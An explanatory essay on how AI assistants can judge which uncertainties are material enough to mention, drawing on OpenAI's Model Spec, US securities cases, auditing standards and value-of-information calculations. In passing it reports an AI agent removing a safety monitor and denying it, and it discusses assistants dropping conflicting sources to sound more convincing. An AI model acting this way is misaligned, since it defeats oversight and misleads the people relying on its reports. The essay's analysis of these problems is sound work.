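# Teaching AI systems to judge which uncertainties are material enough to raise

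## What makes an uncertainty worth raising

AI assistants rarely have every fact that a request depends on. Their data may be out of date, their sources may disagree, and the request may be vague. Most of these gaps don't affect what the user should do, but an assistant that fails to mention one that does can lead the user into a bad choice. A *material uncertainty* is a doubt, disagreement or missing fact important enough to the person's decision that the assistant should raise it. Lawyers and auditors use "material" in much this way for what a company has to tell its investors, and decision theorists can calculate the value of a missing fact. Teaching language models, the text-generating programs behind today's assistants, to make the same judgment is a newer problem.

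A shop owner might ask an assistant whether to send a customer's parcel by standard or express post. Express costs more but is almost never late, and a late parcel costs the owner a refund. The assistant doesn't know how often standard post runs late on this route, and it has only a rough weight for the parcel. Its two sources for the late-delivery rate, the carrier's own figures and an independent survey, disagree.

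The late-delivery rate could change the choice. Express is a waste of money if standard post is nearly always punctual, but if standard often runs late, the refunds will cost more than the owner saves on postage. The exact weight could not change the choice, at least if a few hundred grams would add the same amount to both prices. The disagreement between the sources matters only if one figure favours standard and the other express, that is, if they fall on opposite sides of the *decision threshold*, the probability at which the best action changes. If both figures are low enough to favour standard post, the owner should choose it whichever source is right.

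Now suppose the parcel holds a wedding dress and the wedding is on Saturday. Even a small chance of delay justifies paying for express, and both sources' estimates are higher than that. Their disagreement may have been material for an ordinary parcel, but it isn't here, because express is the better choice on either estimate. Higher stakes have made this particular doubt less worth mentioning, which is one reason simple rules such as "warn more when more is at risk" do not quite work.

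### Confidence and consequences

*Uncertainty* here includes doubt about the world, about what the user wants, and about whether the assistant has done its own work correctly. *Confidence* is the probability a system assigns to a claim. *Calibration* is how closely stated confidence matches the share of claims that are correct. If a well-calibrated system gives a thousand answers at 80% confidence, about eight hundred are correct. *Stakes* are the size of the loss if the system or the user acts on a wrong belief.

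An assistant can respond to a doubt in several ways. A *flag* is any caveat, stated assumption, question or request for confirmation that raises the doubt. A *clarifying question* is one the assistant asks the user before acting, to settle something the request left open. A *hedge* is wording that weakens a claim, such as "probably" or "I may be wrong". Hedges are easy to add, but many of them raise no particular doubt. For example, "delivery times may vary" doesn't help the shop owner decide whether to pay for express. *Abstention* is declining to answer instead of guessing.

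Good calibration isn't enough to decide which uncertainties to raise, because that also depends on what happens if the assistant is wrong. Suppose the assistant is 80% sure that the parcel falls in the lower of two weight bands and 80% sure that the carrier delivers on Saturdays, and that both figures are perfectly calibrated. Only the doubt about Saturdays is useful to the owner, because a mistake about the weight band raises both prices by the same amount, but a mistake about Saturdays means the dress arrives after the wedding. Even a small doubt can be worth raising when a mistake could do serious harm. For example, a cook who is 99% sure that a sauce contains no peanuts should still mention the doubt to a guest with a severe allergy.

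An assistant must be well calibrated to judge which uncertainties are worth raising. If it reports 99% confidence but is right 80% of the time, it will leave out doubts it should raise, however well it judges the stakes. But to tell whether a doubt is material, it also needs to know what the user is choosing between and how bad each outcome would be, much of which only the user knows.

### Missed flags and false flags

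An assistant can make two kinds of error: failing to raise a material uncertainty (a *missed flag*) or raising an immaterial one (a *false flag*). A missed flag harms the decision, and the person affected often cannot trace the harm back to it. The shop owner sees a late parcel and an angry customer, but cannot know that the assistant had two conflicting figures and picked one without saying so.

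A false flag usually does much less harm than a missed one, but an assistant can produce dozens of them in a day. A caveat takes a few seconds to read, while a question can take longer to deal with because the work may stop until the user replies. *Over-hedging*, adding hedges, disclaimers or questions that do not help the person decide, can also spoil a good answer. For example, an owner who finds five caveats under a sound recommendation of standard post may pay for express to be safe. The most common form of over-hedging is perhaps *boilerplate*, warning text that stays the same whatever the case. People who see a warning on every answer may stop reading warnings and overlook an important one, so enough false flags can do the same damage as a missed one.

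A good measure of an assistant's judgment counts both the material uncertainties it fails to raise and the immaterial ones it raises, because an assistant could avoid the first error by raising everything and the second by raising nothing. The hard part is weighing the two errors against each other, and how much each matters depends on the case.

### What OpenAI asks of its models

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. The version of 27 October 2025 (OpenAI, 2025) has sections on expressing uncertainty and on assumptions and clarifying questions. Although OpenAI has since revised the document, that version remains useful for its detailed reasoning about when a doubt deserves a mention. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), an August update added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised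 the document around five values, as explained in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. One is honesty and transparency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises as including truthfulness about what the model is uncertain of. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new texts and found them philosophically and practically similar.

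Its rule of thumb is that the model should mention a doubt if hearing of it "would (or should) influence the user's behavior", which is in effect a test of materiality. The word "should" covers warnings that a stubborn user would ignore but ought to heed. But "would" also lets in caveats that influence behaviour for no good reason, such as one about the parcel's weight that might frighten the owner into paying for express. The rule makes most sense if it relies mainly on "should".

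OpenAI tells the model to consider how uncertain it is and how much a wrong answer could harm the user, from minor embarrassment to serious physical injury. High-stakes situations call for more caution and more explicit wording. Both factors are sensible to consider, but neither measures materiality, and even together they can mislead. The assistant could be completely unsure of the parcel's weight when the weight doesn't matter. In the wedding dress case, the disagreement and the stakes are both large, but the choice is clear. The rule of thumb works better in these cases than the two factors underlying it.

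The same section ranks the possible outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer, and a confident wrong answer. It doesn't specify how much better each outcome is than the next. If a model is 90% sure, hedging gives up a little value in the nine cases out of ten where the answer is right and limits the harm in the tenth. Hedging is therefore worthwhile only if the harm it prevents in a wrong case is more than nine times the value it gives up in a right one. That seems unlikely for a trivia question but is easy to believe for a drug dose. The ranking is the same for both, so a model can't tell from it when to hedge.

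Treating all hedges alike also ignores how useful some of them are. "Send it standard, unless it has to be there by Saturday" is in a sense a hedged answer, but for many owners it is better than a confident "send it standard", because they know exactly what would change the advice. OpenAI allows for such hedges. Some of the phrases it suggests name the source of the doubt, such as "If my sources are correct", while others, such as "I think" and "It might be", are vaguer. It adds that the ranking is no reason to avoid expressing uncertainty, and that the model should first try to reduce its uncertainty by reasoning or by using tools such as web search. If a doubtful detail is inessential, the model should leave it out, so that the user gets neither a possible error nor a caveat.

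By default the model should avoid percentages and use conversational language. This is probably easier to read, but it loses useful detail in cases like the parcel. An owner who knows roughly what late deliveries cost could make much more use of "about one in twenty arrives late" than of "it might be late".

OpenAI advises that the model weigh the harm of a wrong assumption against the inconvenience of asking, and try to find the missing information in context or outside sources before asking the user. Trivial questions "may be better if stated as an assumption that the user can correct". In one example, a user asks for popular colleges in Rochester, a name shared by cities in New York and Minnesota. The preferred reply lists colleges in Rochester, New York, and ends by inviting the user to say if they meant a different Rochester. A reply that only asks which city the user means counts as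 a violation. The guess is more likely to be right, in which case the user has the answer straight away, and a wrong guess wastes only a few seconds.

Another user sends a blurry photograph of a pill bottle and asks what the pill is for. OpenAI wants the model to explain that it can't read the label and ask for the name of the medication. Guessing that the pill looks like ibuprofen is a violation because someone might swallow it. Replying only "I can't answer that" is also a violation. It avoids the dangerous error but leaves the user without an answer that one question would have got them.

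The line is less clear when a user asks who is on "the giants" roster. The model should ask which of several teams the user means unless it has some context, such as a record that the user follows the San Francisco team. Guessing San Francisco without such context is a violation, even though a wrong guess about baseball does hardly more harm than a wrong guess about colleges. The difference is presumably in the odds, since one Rochester is a much more likely meaning than the other, while several Giants teams have large followings. OpenAI does not explain this, so a model trained on the examples would have to infer the reason or simply copy the pattern.

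Guidance on which uncertainties to raise leaves room for judgment, partly by design. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes such guidance as decision rubrics for grey areas, where no single mechanical rule will do, with examples chosen close to the boundary. It lists communicating uncertainty well among the skills that explicit rules may never fully capture, and concedes that a model rarely knows the user's full situation or what the user will do with an answer. It also describes the Spec as a target, usually set up to three months ahead of what current models do, and the gap can be serious. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reported OpenAI's admission that its models still fell short of the October 2026 version, a week after the company had disclosed that one of its agents removed a safety monitor and then denied it.

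When an assistant acts for its user, a wrong assumption can do irreversible damage. OpenAI's examples include a financial transaction and a text meant for a spouse that goes to an ex. In such cases the 2025 version favours asking first. It also suggests making mistakes easier to reverse. If a user asks the model to delete old promotional emails, it should offer to archive them instead, so that the user can recover anything it misjudged. Doubts about individual messages then matter much less, and the model has fewer questions to ask. Mowshowitz notes that in the 2026 version, controlling and communicating side effects has gone from a "root" rule, which nobody outside OpenAI can override, to one that a user can explicitly set aside.

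Asking about everything is no safer. OpenAI warns that repeated confirmations for trivial actions could train users to approve every request automatically, so the confirmations would no longer protect them. It proposes agreeing on the scope of a task at the start, settling "the most consequential uncertainties about the user's goals and values" all at once. For a business trip to London, the model lists its assumptions about dates, non-stop flights, hotel area and budget in a single message for the user to correct, and then books.

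The model should be similarly selective when it reports afterwards. It should account for the side effects of its advice or actions, especially those the request did not clearly imply. If the list is long, it should put the key points first and offer the full record on request. For example, an assistant that had booked two hundred parcels could begin with the three it was unable to insure and give the other details if the owner wants them. Flagging something trivial then does less harm, because a reader who never opens the full record won't see it. The model still has to judge which items are important enough to put first.

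The instruction on layered reporting comes from a section headed "Do not lie", where OpenAI also counts some omissions as lies. The model should not deliberately withhold information that "would materially change the user's understanding of the truth". The rule of thumb instead concerns what the user does. If a parcel is only going across town, learning that the carrier's punctuality figures leave out rural routes would change the owner's understanding of the figures but not the owner's choice. The advice on expressing uncertainty is also a guideline that context alone can override, while only an explicit instruction can override the rule against lying. But that rule covers only deliberate withholding, so an assistant that never noticed its sources disagreed hasn't broken it, even though the owner is still left uninformed.

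## How securities law and auditing decide what is material

American courts have spent decades deciding which facts a company must tell its investors, and auditors judge which errors in a company's accounts are serious enough to correct. Judges and regulators wrote their rules for public documents and lawsuits, so they don't fully suit an assistant that answers one person. But an assistant faces several of the same problems, such as what to do about unlikely events, weak evidence and small errors that add up.

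### The reasonable shareholder

The standard definition of materiality comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *TSC Industries, Inc. v. Northway, Inc.* (1976). National Industries had bought 34% of TSC from its founder and the founder's family, and five of TSC's ten directors were National's nominees. In 1969 TSC's board approved a plan to sell all the company's assets to National in exchange for National's securities. The two companies sent TSC's shareholders a proxy statement (a document asking for their votes) recommending the deal, which went through. Northway, a TSC shareholder, sued, arguing that the statement had left out material facts about National's control of TSC and about the deal's terms.

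An appeals court had treated a fact as material if a reasonable shareholder "might" consider it important. The Supreme Court found this too broad and replaced "might" with "would". Under the Court's test, a company has left out a material fact if there is a "substantial likelihood" that the fact would have seemed important to a reasonable shareholder who was choosing how to vote. In other words, the fact would have significantly altered the "total mix" of information the shareholder had.

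The Court worried that, under a lower threshold, managers afraid of being sued for very large damages might "bury the shareholders in an avalanche of trivial information", which would hardly help shareholders decide. Training can create much the same incentive for a language model, even though people can sue its developer but not the model itself. If graders penalise every missed flag and overlook the false ones, a model will probably learn to warn about everything.

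Whether a fact is material also depends on what the reader already knows. Northway complained that the proxy statement didn't mention that National's president chaired TSC's board. But the statement had prominently disclosed National's 34% stake and its five directors, so shareholders could already see that National had influence. Given those disclosures, the Court did not think the chairmanship was obviously important. If the statement had left out the stake and the directors, the Court would have found it misleading without a trial.

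The companies had also told regulators that National "may be deemed" TSC's parent, but the proxy statement left this out. Because National's control of TSC was disputed, the statement would have needed a disclaimer alongside the admission, and the Court doubted that shareholders would have learned much from the two together. Assistants also write such pairs, as in "The parcel could arrive late, although it will probably be on time," from which the shop owner learns little.

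A fact can be material under *TSC* even if it would not have changed the vote. It only needs to have had "actual significance" in a reasonable shareholder's deliberations, which is a looser test than whether the fact changes the right action. Suppose the shop owner should pay for express only if more than 10% of standard parcels arrive late, and the carrier reports 2% while the independent survey finds 9%. Standard post is the better choice on either figure. But 9% is close to the limit, and the owner may have only a rough idea of what a late parcel costs. A reasonable owner would probably still want to hear about the disagreement, which would make it material under *TSC*.

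The U.S. Supreme Court had a practical reason for the looser test. Ideally, it said, a judge would find out whether shareholders would have approved the deal with full information, but nobody can establish that with certainty. The Court resolved such doubts in the shareholders' favour, partly because managers control what goes into the statement. An assistant has a similar difficulty, because it rarely knows exactly how much it would take to change the user's decision. This seems a good argument for raising doubts that come close to changing the choice. But the looser test also lets in more doubts that turn out to make no difference, and this problem arises much more often for an assistant that answers questions all day than for a company holding a vote.

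The "reasonable shareholder" stands in for the thousands of different people who read the same company statement, and gives judges a standard that doesn't depend on what one of them later claims to have wanted. An assistant usually writes for one person and may know a good deal about them. It could begin with what a reasonable person in the user's position would want to know, and adjust as it learns more. Most travellers don't much care whether a hotel's lift is working, but if the user has mentioned a wheelchair, the assistant should raise any doubt about it.

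Reasonable people can disagree about materiality even when they have all the facts. The proxy statement reported a bank's opinion that the terms were fair and offered a "substantial premium" over the market price. It didn't mention that the bank had valued the warrants in the deal (rights to buy National's shares at a fixed price) at about $3.50 each, when they were trading at $5.25. A holder of TSC common stock would have calculated a premium of 22% from the printed prices, but only 2% with the warrants at $3.50. The companies answered that TSC's share price had already risen on news of the deal, and that the premium over the earlier price was 14% even with the warrants at $3.50. The Court left it to a trial to decide whether shareholders had been misled and whether the gap between 22% and 14% was material. Anyone who grades an assistant's flags as simply right or wrong will also face cases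 where reasonable people disagree.

### Unlikely events

The *TSC* test is hard to apply to something that may never happen, such as the possible merger at issue in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Basic v. Levinson* (1988). The company Basic publicly denied three times in 1977 and 1978 that it was negotiating a merger, though its directors and officers had been talking with a possible buyer, Combustion Engineering, since September 1976. In December 1978 Basic's board endorsed an offer of $46 a share, and people who had sold their shares after the first denial sued.

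Basic argued that merger talks are not material until the two sides agree on price and structure. Supporters of this rule pointed out that it protects secret negotiations and is easy to follow. The Court replied that secrecy does not affect whether investors would find the talks significant, and that a rule that makes one event decisive will always cover too much or too little. It preferred to weigh the probability of the merger against its magnitude. A takeover is about the most important thing that can happen to a small company, so talks can be material at an early stage even though most such talks fail. Board resolutions, instructions to investment bankers and actual negotiations are evidence of probability, while the size of the companies and the likely premium over the market price are evidence of magnitude.

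Multiplying an event's probability by its magnitude gives a rough idea of its materiality, though the Court gave no formula. If Basic's shares had been trading at $20 (an invented figure), a 10% chance of a $46 offer would have added $2.60, or 13%, to the expected value of each share. A new contract that was 90% certain but worth only ten cents a share would have added nine cents, so the merger would have mattered more to investors despite being much less likely.

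OpenAI asks its models to consider much the same two factors, but weighing probability against magnitude works better for shares than for most users' decisions. Almost any change in a share's expected value changes the price at which an investor should buy or sell. Someone choosing between standard and express post has only two options, and the same one may still be better after a large change in the expected harm from a delay, as in the wedding dress example.

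The appeals court in *Basic* had gone too far in the other direction by holding that once a company denies that talks exist, the talks become material because they make the denial untrue. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected this as well, since a false statement about something insignificant is still insignificant to investors. An assistant should probably be stricter and correct even insignificant errors. If it notices that it dated a survey to March instead of April, it should fix the date in its work, but it needn't interrupt the user to say so.

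### Weak evidence

*Matrixx Initiatives v. Siracusano* (2011) concerned Zicam, a nasal spray and gel that may have cost some users their sense of smell. According to the New York Times, the plaintiffs said that the manufacturer, Matrixx, received reports of this between 1999 and 2004, when Zicam brought in about 70% of its sales. Matrixx did not disclose the reports and in 2003 described itself as "poised for growth". The plaintiffs also alleged, according to the Wisconsin Law Journal (2011), that Matrixx forecast that revenue would rise by 50% and then 80%, and publicly insisted that Zicam's key ingredient was safe, though it had done no studies to disprove a link to loss of smell. The share price fell in 2004 after a television programme reported the problem.

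Matrixx wanted a rule that reports of side effects are material only if they are statistically significant, meaning roughly that chance alone would rarely produce so many. Bloomberg Law's *Trapped in the Matrixx* says the proposed cut-off was the 0.05 level, which is usual in medical research. All nine justices rejected the rule. A summary by the law firm Faegre Drinker, *Supreme Court Decides Matrixx Initiatives Inc. v. Siracusano*, explains that doctors, regulators and courts often act on evidence of causation that is not statistically significant, so reasonable investors sometimes would too. Investors may also care how other people will react. Bloomberg Law notes that sufficiently disturbing reports could prompt action by the Food and Drug Administration or expensive lawsuits. A report could therefore matter to an investor even if further research were to clear the product.

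Complaints alone aren't enough either, since almost any widely used medicine attracts a few. The Court looked for "something more", which could come from the source, content and context of the reports. Cozen O'Connor's *Supreme Court Noses the Door Open a Bit Wider for Plaintiffs* quotes the Court's view that this was not a case about "a handful of anecdotal reports". Matrixx had allegedly heard from three reliable medical professionals. The decision let the lawsuit go ahead without settling whether the allegations were true.

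The equivalent for an assistant would be a rule such as "mention any doubt of more than 5%". Such a rule would be easy to train and check, but it would leave out a 1% chance of peanuts in a sauce and include many doubts about the weight of parcels. Source, content and context are better guides. Ten anonymous complaints about a hotel's breakfast may deserve no mention, but two detailed, independent reports of a leaking gas heater do. The user can also ask how good the evidence is, which a reader of Matrixx's forecasts could not easily do.

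Courts can do without fixed cut-offs for materiality because they have months to examine each case. An assistant has to decide in seconds, often with nobody checking the decision, and its developer may want it to treat similar cases alike. Some rules of thumb are probably unavoidable, so the question is how much weight to give them.

### Silence and half-truths

A company does not always have to disclose a material fact. As HBW Insight (2011) reported, the Court noted in *Matrixx* that a company can limit its duty to disclose by being careful about what it tells investors. Matrixx got into trouble because it made optimistic statements that the reports undermined.

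The U.S. Supreme Court's *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L. P.* (2024) took this further. Macquarie owned a business that stored liquids such as No. 6 fuel oil, which typically contains close to 3% sulphur. In 2016 the International Maritime Organization, a United Nations agency, adopted a rule limiting the sulphur in ships' fuel to 0.5% by 2020. Macquarie didn't discuss the rule in its public offering documents. In February 2018 it announced that customers were renting less storage, partly because the market for No. 6 oil was declining. Its share price then fell by about 41%.

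A separate regulation requires companies to describe known trends or uncertainties that are reasonably likely to have a material effect on their revenue or income. Moab, an investor, argued that breaking this requirement was enough for a claim under Rule 10b-5(b), the main anti-fraud rule. The Court unanimously disagreed. The rule covers lies and *half-truths*, which are true statements that leave out a critical qualification, but not *pure omissions*, where a company says nothing on the subject. In the Court's example, a child who has eaten a whole cake makes a pure omission by not telling the parents, and tells a half-truth by saying "I had dessert." A seller also tells a half-truth by mentioning two new roads planned near a property but not a third that might cut through it.

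The decision concerned only what private investors can sue for under one rule, so it offers limited support for staying silent. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, can still punish a company that fails to describe a known uncertainty. Another law makes companies liable for leaving required facts out of the registration statement for a new security. The Court also declined to say exactly when a statement becomes a half-truth.

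Most missed flags in an assistant's answers would count as half-truths. "Send it standard" suggests that the assistant has no serious reason to think otherwise, so hiding a conflicting figure makes the recommendation misleading. Pure omissions are more likely when an assistant carries out a task. It might book two hundred parcels, report that it has finished, and never bring up insurance at all. (Even here, "finished" could be a half-truth if the owner had asked for insured delivery.)

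An assistant that only had to avoid half-truths could comply by saying less. This is tolerable for companies because other rules require regular reports and investors have other sources, such as analysts and regulators, but a user may have only the assistant. The requirement to describe known uncertainties is therefore the better model, since it applies whether or not the assistant has already mentioned the subject. However, it covers only what is known, so an assistant could escape it by never checking.

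### Boilerplate and buried warnings

The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 gives companies some protection when their forecasts turn out wrong, but the protection can depend on warnings identifying the important factors that could make results differ from the forecast. Boilerplate such as "actual results may vary" doesn't qualify, because it fits any forecast by any company. A useful warning for Macquarie's investors would have mentioned the 0.5% sulphur limit, the date it took effect, and how much of the company's storage held oil above the limit.

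Assistants have their own boilerplate, such as "I may make mistakes" or "consult a professional". One sign of boilerplate is that it would fit equally well under the answer to an unrelated question, so it can't tell the user much about this one. A developer could follow the law's example by giving no credit for such sentences when grading a model's answers. If any caveat earned credit, a model could easily get it without working out what is uncertain.

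A specific warning can also fail if the reader can't find it. In 2018 the International Accounting Standards Board (IASB), whose standards most countries outside the United States use, changed its definition of "material" to cover this. Information is now material if omitting, misstating or *obscuring* it could reasonably be expected to influence the decisions of the main users of the accounts. A company can obscure a fact by describing it vaguely, scattering it across the document or surrounding it with trivia. The board also raised the threshold by changing "could influence" to "could reasonably be expected to influence", much as the Supreme Court had done when it replaced "might" with "would".

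By this standard, an assistant that lists a dangerous drug interaction ninth among twelve caveats has not really raised it. An evaluation that only searches the answer for the warning would still give full marks. A fairer evaluation would test whether a reader in a normal hurry would notice the interaction. That test would also count the eleven other caveats against the answer.

### A small error that changes the result

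Auditors have long used a rule of thumb that an error of less than 5% is immaterial. By the late 1990s some companies were taking advantage of it. FindLaw's *SEC Release On Materiality In Financial Disclosure* quotes Arthur Levitt, then the SEC's chairman, complaining that they deliberately recorded errors within a percentage ceiling and then excused them as too small to matter. The SEC's *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (1999) was the staff's response. It accepts 5% as a starting point but not as a substitute for looking at the circumstances. (Like other staff bulletins, it sets out the staff's views and is not a formal rule.)

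Suppose two companies each have true revenue of $200 million. Company A has costs of $200.3 million, so it makes a small loss, while Company B has costs of $180 million. Both mistakenly record $0.5 million of January's sales in December.

| In $ millions | A, true | A, reported | B, true | B, reported |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Revenue | 200.0 | 200.5 | 200.0 | 200.5 |
| Costs | 200.3 | 200.3 | 180.0 | 180.0 |
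| Profit or loss | −0.3 | +0.2 | +20.0 | +20.5 |

The error is about 0.25% of revenue at both companies. At Company B it raises profit by 2.5%, which probably wouldn't change anyone's decision. At Company A it turns a loss into a profit. If A's bank can demand its money back after a loss-making year, the error also hides a danger to the whole company. The error is far more than 5% of A's tiny profit, so under the 5% rule it is material if the auditor measures it against profit but not if the auditor measures it against revenue.

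The SEC staff list circumstances that can make a small error material. For example, the error might change a loss into income, hide a change in a trend or a failure to meet analysts' expectations, affect whether the company meets the terms of a loan, increase managers' pay or conceal an illegal transaction. In several of these cases, the error moves a figure past a threshold that someone will act on.

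An assistant should look for such thresholds too. The parcel's exact weight made no difference to the earlier choice, but if the carrier refuses standard parcels over two kilograms and this one weighs about 1,990 grams, a 1% uncertainty in the weight is worth raising. Finding these thresholds is harder for an assistant than for accountants, who know most of them in advance because loan contracts and analysts' forecasts are written down. An assistant may learn a user's budget, deadline or luggage allowance only by asking.

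Materiality also depends on how precisely a figure can be known. The staff quote an accounting principle that a deviation which would be material in an easily measured item, such as unpaid bills, may be trivial in an estimate of what a lawsuit will cost, which readers expect to be rough. Similarly, if an assistant is wrong by two minutes, the error is serious for a train's departure time but trivial for the length of a country walk. The assistant may still need to say that a figure is an estimate if the user could mistake it for a measurement.

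The staff also discuss deliberate misstatements. Intent does not by itself make a misstatement material, but it can be good evidence of materiality, because managers who alter a figure to improve reported earnings presumably think investors will care about the difference. People who review an AI assistant's records could use similar evidence. If the assistant's working notes show that it found a conflicting source and dropped it to make a recommendation more convincing, the conflict was probably worth mentioning.

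Investors' likely reaction is also evidence, though the bulletin calls it "too blunt an instrument" to rely on alone. Managers should consider whether they expect a correction to move the share price a lot, but they can't assume an error is immaterial just because they expect no reaction. A user's likely reaction is similarly useful but incomplete evidence for an assistant, and the words "would (or should)" in OpenAI's rule of thumb allow for this.

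American companies must keep reasonably accurate books, so they may have to correct even an immaterial error. SEC staff do not expect a company to spend heavily on fixing a small mistake, but leaving a known mistake alone is unlikely to be reasonable if fixing it costs almost nothing. Similarly, an AI assistant that can settle an immaterial doubt with a quick search should often do so without mentioning it, particularly if someone may later use the same figure for another purpose.

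### Errors that add up

Several errors can be material together even if none is material alone. The SEC staff tell auditors to consider each error separately and then all of them together. Errors in opposite directions don't necessarily cancel out. If a company overstates both revenue and expenses by the same large amount, its profit is right, but its accounts still mislead anyone who cares about revenue. Small errors can also build up over several years until the total is material.

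Auditors outside the United States mostly follow the International Standards on Auditing (ISAs), which set out a procedure for applying materiality. Under ISA 320, the auditor first sets a materiality figure for the accounts as a whole, say $1 million. The auditor then sets a lower figure, *performance materiality*, to plan the detailed checks, say $700,000. The difference leaves room for errors that the auditor doesn't find, and for small ones that add up. Under ISA 450, the auditor lists every error discovered unless it is *clearly trivial*, meaning that it is an order of magnitude well below a material error. An auditor might draw that line at $50,000. If there is any doubt about whether an error is clearly trivial, the auditor lists it. The American standards for auditing listed companies are similar.

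With these figures, eight errors of $150,000 would each be well below materiality. But if all eight inflate profit, they total $1.2 million, and the auditor cannot accept the accounts as they stand. An auditor who discarded every error below $1 million would miss this.

AI assistants face the same problem when they make plans. If an itinerary rests on ten independent assumptions, each 95% likely to hold, there is about a 60% chance that all ten will. The assumptions may not need individual caveats, but the assistant should tell the traveller that there is roughly a 40% chance that at least one will fail, and perhaps which two or three failures would be hardest to fix. In a long task, a minor assumption from the first hour can also become important once later steps depend on it.

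An assistant also needs to be careful with offsetting errors. Suppose a hotel may cost £100 more than expected and the flight £100 less. The total is unaffected, so the assistant might mention neither. But if the user's employer limits what it pays for hotels, the user could still end up £100 out of pocket.

An assistant could keep a list of small doubts, as auditors do with small errors, instead of either raising or forgetting each one. It would drop clearly trivial doubts and speak up when an item on the list, or the list as a whole, becomes material. But it can't easily add up its doubts the way an auditor adds up errors, because the errors are all in dollars, while doubts about a visa, a train and a hotel have no common unit. The assistant would have to translate each doubt into something like the chance that the trip fails or the likely loss to the user, and these estimates may be much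 less reliable than the entries in a company's accounts. Even auditors, with a common unit and detailed standards, do not always agree on what is material.

### Who decides what matters

An assistant that filters its doubts partly decides for the user what is important. It may get this wrong, and the user may never find out. It could also leave out a true and relevant fact because it expects the user to overreact, which seems worse than an honest mistake about relevance.

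In *Basic*, the U.S. Supreme Court rejected some courts' argument that companies should keep early merger talks quiet because investors would take them too optimistically. Quoting another judge, the Court said this argument "assumes that investors are nitwits" who can't understand that mergers may fall through. Congress had chosen disclosure over "paternalistic withholding of accurate information". But the Court did not object to all filtering. It described the purpose of materiality as removing essentially useless information that a reasonable investor wouldn't consider significant.

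By this reasoning, an assistant may leave out a doubt because it's irrelevant to the decision, but not because the user might handle it badly. If the survey's 9% figure might frighten the owner into paying for express, the assistant can give the figure and explain that standard is still cheaper on average. This makes the answer longer, and some users will still overreact, but it leaves the choice to the person who has to live with it.

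The accounting principles that the SEC staff quote reserve judgments of materiality for "those who have all the facts". A company's managers come reasonably close to this for their own accounts. An AI assistant may find that its sources disagree without having been told that the user needs the information for a wedding on Saturday. This is a reason to ask what a request is for when the user's reply could change which doubts are worth raising.

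The usual reply to the objection is that an assistant can keep the details available. A shareholder reading a proxy statement has only what is on the page, while a user can ask "what else were you unsure about?" An assistant that has kept a list of its smaller doubts can answer from it instead of inventing something plausible. Others could also use the list to check the assistant's judgment afterwards, as courts and the SEC can do with a company's documents. Without the list, a user harmed by a doubt the assistant didn't raise would often have no evidence of what the assistant knew.

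This reply works for borderline doubts but works poorly for material ones, because people rarely ask about a danger they have no reason to suspect, and the assistant still chooses what to put first. Moving a serious warning into the details is close to what the IASB calls obscuring it. A brief pointer, such as "I also made four small assumptions about sizes and dates", helps the user judge whether to look further, though a pointer under every answer would soon become boilerplate.

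Users can also decide for themselves some of what is material, whereas a company can't take instructions from each of its shareholders. Someone might tell an assistant to mention any doubt about allergens, however small, and to ignore price differences of less than £10. The assistant would still have to recognise which doubts the instructions cover.

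## The value of information: when a doubt can change the choice

Judges and auditors decide case by case whether a fact is material, while decision theorists use a formula. They calculate how much better someone can expect to do by learning a missing fact before choosing than by choosing now. This difference is called the *value of information*. It is zero for a fact that could not change the choice, however uncertain that fact is.

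The idea comes from business statistics. According to *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems*, a paper comparing such measures, Robert Schlaifer measured the value of information in 1959 as an expected gain in money. Two years later, he and Howard Raiffa published *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* to make the theory of probability and utility usable for ordinary sampling problems, where a business must decide how much data to collect before acting. They measured the value of information as a gain in *expected utility*, the probability-weighted average of how good the possible outcomes are for the person deciding. Ronald Howard later used a buying price, the most that someone should pay for the information. In a 1966 article, he imagined a company bidding for a building contract and worked out what it should pay a clairvoyant to reveal the lowest rival bid.

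### From beliefs to the value of a question

The calculation starts from a *belief*, b, which gives a probability b(s) to each possible state of the world s. The utility U(a, s) is how good the outcome is if the person takes action a and the state turns out to be s. Someone who has to choose immediately should take the action with the highest expected utility, so the value of acting now is

V(b) = max over actions a of Σ b(s) U(a, s)

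where the sum runs over all the states.

Now suppose the person can ask a question first. Each possible answer y would change the belief from b to a new belief b_y, and the person would then take the best action for that belief. Nobody knows the answer in advance, so the expected value after asking is an average over the answers, weighted by the probability P(y) of each:

Expected value after asking = Σ P(y) V(b_y)

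The value of information is this amount minus V(b). Subtracting the cost of asking, c, gives the net value:

Net value = Σ P(y) V(b_y) − V(b) − c

*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies these formulas to AI assistants. The paper's assistant asks the question with the highest net value, and acts once no question has a net value above zero.

Not counting the time, money or effort needed to get it, information can't have negative value, because someone who gets an answer can always ignore it and do what they would have done anyway. Its value is zero if the same action is best after every possible answer. The possible new beliefs, weighted by their probability, average out to the current one, so the action's expected utility is the same on average. *Sequential Decisions*, a set of lecture slides, states that if free evidence might change a decision that can wait, waiting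 for it is strictly better.

### The parcel in numbers

Suppose standard post costs £10, express costs £30 and is never late, and a late parcel costs the shop owner £150. If p is the probability that standard post is late, the average cost of using it is 10 + 150p pounds. This equals the price of express when p is 20/150, or 13.3%. The owner should choose standard post below this decision threshold and express above it.

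The owner has two late-delivery rates, one from the carrier and one from the independent survey. Suppose exactly one is right, and the two are equally likely to be the right one. The table shows how three versions of the problem work out.

| | 5% or 10% late, £150 loss | 5% or 25% late, £150 loss | 5% or 10% late, £300 loss |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Decision threshold | 13.3% | 13.3% | 6.7% |
| Average of the two rates | 7.5% | 15% | 7.5% |
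| Cost of standard at that average | £21.25 | £32.50 | £32.50 |
| Cost of express | £30 | £30 | £30 |
| Best choice now | Standard, £21.25 | Express, £30 | Express, £30 |
| Best choice if the lower rate is right | Standard, £17.50 | Standard, £17.50 | Standard, £25 |
| Best choice if the higher rate is right | Standard, £25 | Express, £30 | Express, £30 |
| Average cost after learning which is right | £21.25 | £23.75 | £27.50 |
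| Value of settling the disagreement | £0 | £6.25 | £2.50 |

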